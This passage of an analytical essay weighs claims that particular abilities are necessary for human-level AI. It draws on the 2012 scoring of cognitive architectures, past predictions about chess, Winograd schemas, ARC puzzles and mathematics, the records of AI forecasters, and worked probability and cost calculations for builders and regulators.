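In their 2012 review, Thórisson and Helgasson also used their list to rank systems, giving each architecture up to five points on each of four themes, for a maximum of 20. The table combines the totals with the review's short verdicts on each theme.

| Architecture | Real time | Resource management | Learning | Self-modification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ikon Flux | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 17 |
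| CLARION | Limited | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| LIDA | Limited | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| NARS | Yes | Some | Yes | No | 15 |
| OSCAR | Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 9 |
| Ymir | Yes | Yes, but crude | Only in added modules | No | 8 |
| Soar | No | No | Yes | No | 7 |
| AKIRA | No | Yes | Partial | No | 7 |
| ACT-R | No | No | Yes | No | 6 |

The scores are their own "best effort", and they gave no rule for turning a verdict into points. Three themes can supply at most 15 points, so CLARION, LIDA and NARS must have received either full marks for "limited" or "some", or points for a theme with the verdict "No". A simple alternative is to give two points for each "yes", one for anything partial and none for "no". OSCAR and Ymir then get five points each, level with NARS and ahead of CLARION and LIDA on four. A score out of five for each theme can capture differences that a one-word verdict misses,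 but the middle of the ranking clearly depends on the scoring method.

Ikon Flux ranks first either way, but it had the least evidence behind it. A top mark was supposed to require strong demonstrated results, yet Thórisson and Helgasson noted that demonstrations of the system's learning and self-modification were lacking. They called its score only indicative because nobody had rigorously evaluated it. The project that helped fund their review was also developing AERA, which drew heavily on Ikon Flux. That is a reason for caution, though Thórisson and Helgasson also judged Thórisson's own Ymir harshly, grouping it with systems they called "sophisticated thermostats".

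The builders of two of the systems disputed the details. McCall and Franklin denied that LIDA ignores the availability of resources, and said that it gives urgent situations more attention and that a timer can end its deliberation. Wang wrote that the review relied mostly on an old version of NARS, and that the new version could set the initial priority of incoming tasks itself. If they are right, both systems deserved more credit for resource management than the review gave them.

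Small errors like these matter because the totals are close. If each of the four scores is typically off by one point, independently of the others, a total is typically off by two points, and the difference between two totals by about 2.8. Scoring errors could easily account for Ikon Flux's two-point lead, but they are less likely to explain the six-point gap between NARS and OSCAR.

Adding the scores is also a problem because, if every theme is necessary, a high score in one can't make up for the absence of another. The lowest score should therefore matter most. The same applies to the ten abilities of 2025. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn nine points for speed but be unable to retain anything new. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system that scored 90% overall but couldn't store memories would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend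 reporting all ten scores.

Nobody has tested whether the 2012 score predicts performance. Thórisson and Helgasson couldn't test this because developers had demonstrated the nine systems on largely different tasks and there was no suitable common benchmark. Bieger and Thórisson later proposed judging architectures from their designs, before anyone runs them, which would save a lot of work, but only if the judgements are accurate.

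In a fair test, several raters who had built none of the systems would score each design without seeing its results, and the organisers would check how far the raters agreed. Every system would then control the same simulated robot, with the same computer and mission length, in worlds its builders had never seen. The simulation would keep running while the system computed. The organisers would decide beforehand how to measure success, for example by how long the robot survived and how accurately it mapped its surroundings.

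With only nine systems, chance could plausibly explain any correlation between the two rankings below about 0.7, so the test should include many more systems. The organisers could also check whether the total or the lowest of the four scores better predicts success.

The same experiment could reveal gaps in the list. If the four themes are enough, systems with the same four scores should do about equally well. Suppose two such systems explore the same simulated sea floor, and one maps ten times as much as the other. If the weaker one keeps mistaking shadows for holes, the raters should add a score for perception and see whether it improves their predictions in a new set of worlds.

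## Setting a level of confidence

Nobody has run such an experiment, so anyone who relies on a claim that some ability is necessary has to decide how far to trust it. Earlier claims of this kind are a useful guide because machines have since done many of the tasks they were about.

### Chess without general intelligence

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter made a firmer prediction in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He accepted that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but thought "they will not be exclusively chess programs". He expected them to have general intelligence, and said they might turn down a game because they would rather talk about poetry.

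IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1996 and won the rematch in 1997. Between the two matches, the computer scientist Ernest Davis noted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the machine couldn't learn or form abstractions. It couldn't even answer whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. It could only produce extremely good moves. Because it had no general intelligence, Deep Blue is an unusually clear counterexample to the idea that playing chess at that level requires it.

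Davis still thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense. In his view, Kasparov won in 1996 because he could step back from the game, see where Deep Blue was weak and exploit it. Deep Blue's win in the rematch undid that argument about chess. Davis had allowed for this possibility, and wrote that a reasoner who can abstract would still be far more creative and adaptable than one who can't. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that chess requires abstraction.

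### Pronouns and common sense

In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," readers know at once that "it" is the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" becomes the suitcase. Pairs of sentences like this are called Winograd schemas, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed them as a test of whether a machine can think, arguing that the answer depends on background knowledge that isn't in the sentence. The paper called it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of the changed word could flip the answer in Winograd's own example, and it expected that a large body of English text would not help much.

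*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that at a contest in 2016, no system did much better than chance, which is 50%. In May 2019 a system that Kocijan had helped to build got 72.5% right, and by November another had reached 90.1%, close to the scores of most human test-takers. Both were language models trained on large amounts of text.

The prediction about text was therefore wrong. It is harder to say whether the models lacked background knowledge. They may have picked up facts about trophies and suitcases from their training text, in which case the ability was present in a form the test's designers hadn't expected. Kocijan and colleagues concluded that success on the test does not show common sense. Systems that chose the right answer apparently still couldn't identify the right explanation for it. Writing sentences without accidental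 clues is also very hard. In a later collection, a system could solve one example just because "anxiety" and "nerves" often occur together.

Several people had predicted this, including Hofstadter, who warned Davis in February 2011 that engineers would find clever techniques for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, thought a smart graduate student could beat the test, and Kocijan was a graduate student when he did much of the work of beating it. Hofstadter's 2011 prediction was right, unlike his 1979 view that a narrow task needed a general ability.

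### Puzzles designed to require reasoning

Each of the first ARC puzzles, which Chollet published in 2019, shows a few examples of one coloured grid turning into another. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *On the Measure of Intelligence* judged that no existing machine learning technique, including deep learning, seemed able to approach the puzzles. It suggested a solver that builds small programs from basic human concepts, which developers would have to hard-code. It argued that a machine that matched people on the puzzles could learn a wide range of tasks from a handful of demonstrations, including tasks that normally require "human-like fluid intelligence".

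For five years this looked like a good judgement. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, gave 800 of the puzzles to 1,729 people and found that 790 of them were solved by at least one person within three attempts. They described AI's progress since 2019 as limited. Three months later, OpenAI's o3, using a great deal of computation, scored 87.5% on a set of puzzles held back from the public. o3 was a language model that reasoned at length, with no hard-coded concepts of the kind Chollet had in mind.

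But o3 could do many other things, so its success doesn't show that a narrow system would have been enough. A much smaller system provides better evidence. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only such puzzles. It solved 44% of a public set, but only 7% of the harder puzzles in the second series, ARC-AGI-2. A narrow learner can evidently solve almost half of the first series, but this result doesn't show whether the rest requires fluid intelligence or a somewhat better narrow learner.

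The same has now happened with the second series. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the series' private puzzles this year, and that the winner reached 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for last year's winner. Chollet's guess about method was fairly accurate here. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that write and test programs for each puzzle, and a further step that revises their answers. They scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard. A general language model writes the programs, though, and Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than any single component.

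ARC Prize, which made the third series (the games with no stated aim), expected that an AI system might need many more actions than a person even when it solved a game, because it would have to explore more. To its credit, the foundation reported the opposite result for GPT-6 Astra, which needed 51.7% fewer actions per level, on average, than the median person who finished the level.

### New mathematics

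If two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, 31 dominoes cannot cover the remaining 62 squares. Someone could try arrangements for years, but counting colours is enough to show this. Every domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other.

In *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) uses this puzzle to explain insight, which means restructuring a problem instead of working through it step by step. He argues that the models of the time could repeat published insights but could not solve insight problems with no known answer, as a general intelligence would have to.

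Within about a year, models were solving open problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions in passing that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI also seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

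If open problems like these require insight, Roitblat was wrong about what such models could do, but the results don't show whether they require it. A model may have restructured the problem, or it may have tried an enormous number of routes. Roitblat rightly warned that nobody can infer a method from success alone. His complaint that people supply the machines with well-structured problems also still has some merit, because an open conjecture comes with an exact statement and a clear standard for a proof.

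The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has a related complaint that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. No result can count for or against this view unless someone names a task that needs the spark.

### Claims that held up

People retell failed predictions more often than dull successes, so a list of famous failures would be unfair to the people who make such claims. Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of AI*, wrote that any intellectual work of sufficient scope requires functions such as representation, recognition and the acquisition of knowledge, though systems can implement them differently. Language models fit this well, since they acquire most of their knowledge in training and represent it in their weights, a mechanism quite unlike those in the programs Newell was used to.

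McCarthy's 1959 requirement for some notion of partial success has also held up well. The basic training of a language model depends on it, because the training program measures how wrong each prediction was, not just whether it was wrong.

ARC Prize stated beforehand that a player of its games would have to turn observations into a model that predicts what happens next. Astra visibly did this, recording objects, positions and rules in its notes in a shorthand it had invented. When it could run code, it wrote programs that simulated a maze's guards and checked the programs' predictions against the game. This shows that a successful player had a model, but it doesn't show that every successful player needs one.

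The same games help to judge Thórisson's claims. He told Computer Weekly that future general machine intelligence must above all handle novelty, manage its own experience and represent cause and effect, and Astra did a fair amount of all three. He also said that deep neural networks can't reliably separate causes from coincidences. Astra's play is limited evidence against that, because a player who can press a key and see what changes has an easy way to find causes.

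| Claim | What later did the task | The ability |
|---|---|---|
| Chess needs general intelligence | Deep Blue, 1997 | Absent |
| Winograd schemas need background knowledge | Language models, 2019 | Disputed; perhaps present in a form learned from text |
| The first ARC puzzles need fluid intelligence | o3, 2024 | Not settled; a narrow system solves under half |
| New mathematics needs insight | GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, 2026 | Not tested |
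| Broad intellectual work needs representation, recognition and knowledge | Language models | Present in another form |
| Learning hard things needs a notion of partial success | The training of language models | Present as a graded error |
| Unfamiliar games need a model of their rules | GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Present in notes and code |

Seven hand-picked claims can't give a success rate, but they do suggest a starting level of confidence. Hofstadter's chess claim tied a very broad ability to one narrow task, and narrow tasks tend to have shortcuts. As Roitblat notes, programmers reduced chess to searching a tree of moves. The claims that survived name a function without specifying how the system must perform it, and most concern broad work. A reasonable starting confidence is well below 50% for a claim like Hofstadter's and well above 50% for one like Newell's.

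But Newell's claim is also harder to refute. Deep Blue acquired no knowledge of its own, but a defender can always reply that chess isn't of sufficient scope. According to Musser, researchers used to redraw the line between people and machines after every advance. Sometimes they had learned that the task was easier than it looked. The only way to tell that apart from an excuse is to write down in advance which task, done by which kind of system, would refute the claim.

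### How the forecasters did

Forecasts that machines won't do a task soon often rest on a belief that they lack an ability the task requires. In October 2026 Todd scored about 18 months of AI forecasts and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on world events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and someone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well.

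Forecasters were most wrong about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an unsolved problem like the Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of such a breakthrough by December 2027 at 7%, partly because he thought there might be a large gap between the ability to solve hard problems with known answers and the ability to produce new insights.

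He was also candid about his other forecasts. He expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within his ranges and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. His expectations for AI companies' revenue may prove too optimistic. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output.

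Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent speed-up would last, so he chose a forecast midway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that progress adds points to a score, when it was closer to multiplying the score. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same improvement from 10% would take it to 20%, whereas adding two points would take it only to 12%.

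Some forecasts were much better than this. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other tests were also close, though on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, models scored 20 points higher than the median forecast. Extending a known score by a year is evidently easier than guessing when machines will do something new. Todd's scoring also covers only one unusually fast period, so it doesn't show that every sceptical forecast is too slow.

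People are also too sure of themselves, whichever way they lean. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the answers to various questions about AI. On one question, about how AI would rank in a programming contest, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right whatever the outcome, even though anyone could have guaranteed a correct answer with "between 0% and 100%". So when an expert is 90% sure that autonomy requires some ability, readers should be less sure than that, unless the expert has been right about nine times in ten when claiming that much confidence.

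### What the human case is worth

Nobody has measured the inputs to the calculations below, so the results are only illustrative. The calculations show how to get from evidence to a number, and which inputs matter most.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that an ability is necessary for human-level autonomy and that it is merely useful. They then observe that humans have it. If it is necessary, humans were certain to have it, because they meet the target. If it is only useful, there might still be a 90% chance that they would have it, since evolution and culture tend to supply useful things. By Bayes' rule,

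> P(necessary, given that humans have it) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53

Observing that humans have an ability raises the probability that it is needed from 50% to only about 53%. If there were just a 10% chance that humans would have the ability without needing it, the probability would rise to 91%. But the abilities on most lists are obviously useful, so humans would probably have them anyway, and the smaller increase is more realistic. Even if ten unrelated intelligent species all had the ability, the probability would rise only to 74%, and the existing lists draw overwhelmingly on one species.

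The opposite observation is much stronger evidence. If humans lack an ability and still meet the target, the ability isn't necessary, whatever the starting probability was. For example, people can't redesign their own brains, which is strong evidence that a human-level system doesn't need to be able to redesign itself.

Humans can also be a misleading guide to how abilities depend on one another. Musser points out that people who lose their language through brain damage may still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. He also reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks language models have no such clean division between language and reasoning. A designer who copied the human arrangement could build two parts when one would be enough.

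### Several claims at once

Lists contain several claims, and the whole list is right only if each of them is. If four claims are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is

> 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

To be 90% sure that all four claims on the list are true, someone would have to be about 97.4% sure of each. One doubtful claim greatly lowers confidence in the whole list. If three claims each have a 90% chance of being true and the fourth has a 20% chance, the chance that all four are true is about 15%.

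Claims about minds are rarely independent. If the four claims, each 90% likely, all rested on a single premise, such as the scarcity of computation, they might all be true or all be false, and the chance that all were true could be as high as 90%. If no two could be false at once, that chance would be only 60%. It is safest to judge each claim separately and never quote one level of confidence for a whole list.

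### Averaging over theories

The disagreement between rival theories of intelligence is another source of doubt. Suppose someone gives three theories weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, according to how likely each is to be correct. The first implies that the ability is necessary, the second that it isn't, and the third leaves the chances even. The average is

> 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55

The weights are little more than opinions, because no experiment has tested these theories against each other in a way that would justify 0.4 over 0.2. Moving 0.2 of the weight from the first theory to the second lowers the result to 0.35, and moving it the other way raises it to 0.75.

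The correct theory may also be one that nobody has proposed yet. If the chance of that is 40%, the three known theories share the remaining 60% and contribute 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. The unknown theory could add anything from 0 to 0.4, so the overall probability lies between 0.33 and 0.73. Someone who has to give a single figure might still choose one near the middle, but should expect it to change a lot when better evidence arrives.

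The first theory's "1" shouldn't count if its author just wrote the ability into the definition of intelligence. Dropping that theory and rescaling the other two weights gives an even chance of 0 or 0.5, which averages 0.25. The choice of what counts as evidence can therefore cut the result by more than half, so it deserves more attention than small adjustments to the weights.

### Claims that need no theory

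A critic could fairly reply that some claims don't depend on any theory of intelligence. For example, the explorer's overloaded processor has to leave some pictures out, whatever we discover about minds. Physics rules out a complete lookup table for the explorer. The theorems about world models have been proved, so disagreement among psychologists doesn't make them less certain.

This reply is correct, and for such claims the average over theories is the wrong tool. What remains uncertain is whether the result applies. Someone might be 99% sure that a proof is correct, 80% sure that its assumptions hold for the job in question, and 90% sure that its conclusion means the same as the claim. If these chances are independent, the proof supports the claim with a probability of

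> 0.99 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.71

This level of confidence is a minimum, because the claim could be true for some other reason. Nearly all of the doubt is about whether the theorem fits the job. For example, the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't cover irreversible mistakes such as driving off a cliff. Checking the assumptions against the actual site would therefore help the explorer's makers more than rechecking the algebra.

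### Acting on 60% and on 95%

Whether 60% confidence is enough depends on how much work a mistake would cause. Suppose a builder can add an ability now with seven months' work, and leaving it out by mistake would mean ten months' work later. If there is a 60% chance that the design needs the ability, leaving it out means an expected six months' work later, which is less than the seven months needed to add it now. At 95%, the expected work rises to nine and a half months, so the builder should add it now.

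The builder can also find out. Suppose a one-month trial would reliably show whether the design needs the ability.

| Chance that the ability is needed | Add it now | Leave it out | Run the trial first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| 95% | 7 months | 9.5 months | 7.65 months |

The trial is the best choice at 60% confidence but wastes a month at 95%. If the ability took only two months to add, the builder should add it in both cases. The builder also has to weigh any danger the ability brings, especially with self-modification, where a single bad edit can disable the system. The chance that a particular design needs an ability can also be higher than the chance that every design does, because some designs have no other way to do the job.

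If an evaluator is 95% confident in the claim that a job requires an ability, a system's lack of that ability is a strong reason to refuse it for the job until someone shows under realistic conditions that it can do the work. At 60%, the lack is a reason to test the system on the part of the job where the ability should matter. Suppose a system without the ability passes such a test 20% of the time if the claim is true and 80% of the time if it is false. After one pass, confidence of 60% falls to 27%, but confidence of 95% falls only to 83%. Lowering the 95% to 23% would take three passes on independent tests, and repeating the same easy test three times would not be enough.

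The evaluator also has to be sure that the ability is missing. Astra scored lower on ARC Prize's games because it lost its earlier reasoning, and OpenAI had already found the same problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. With two settings changed, GPT-5.6 Sol tripled its score and finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

For a regulator, even 95% may be too low. Suppose a rule exempts every system that can't modify itself, based on the claim that a system must be able to modify itself to be dangerous. The exemption saves companies $10 million, but if the claim is false, it lets through one system that does $1 billion of damage. If the claim is 60% likely to be true, the expected damage is $400 million, and at 95% it is still $50 million. The exemption is worth having only if the claim is more than 99% likely to be true, and no claim about self-modification is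 close to that certain.

A regulator in that position should define the rule's scope by what systems can do, such as how long they can work unsupervised and what they can access, and treat the ability as one warning sign among others. If inspectors are scarce and confidence in the claim is 95%, it could reasonably send most of them to systems that have the ability. At 60%, it should keep a large share for systems that lack it. Any rule that assumes machines can't yet do something also needs an early review date, given how badly researchers misjudged mathematics in 2024.
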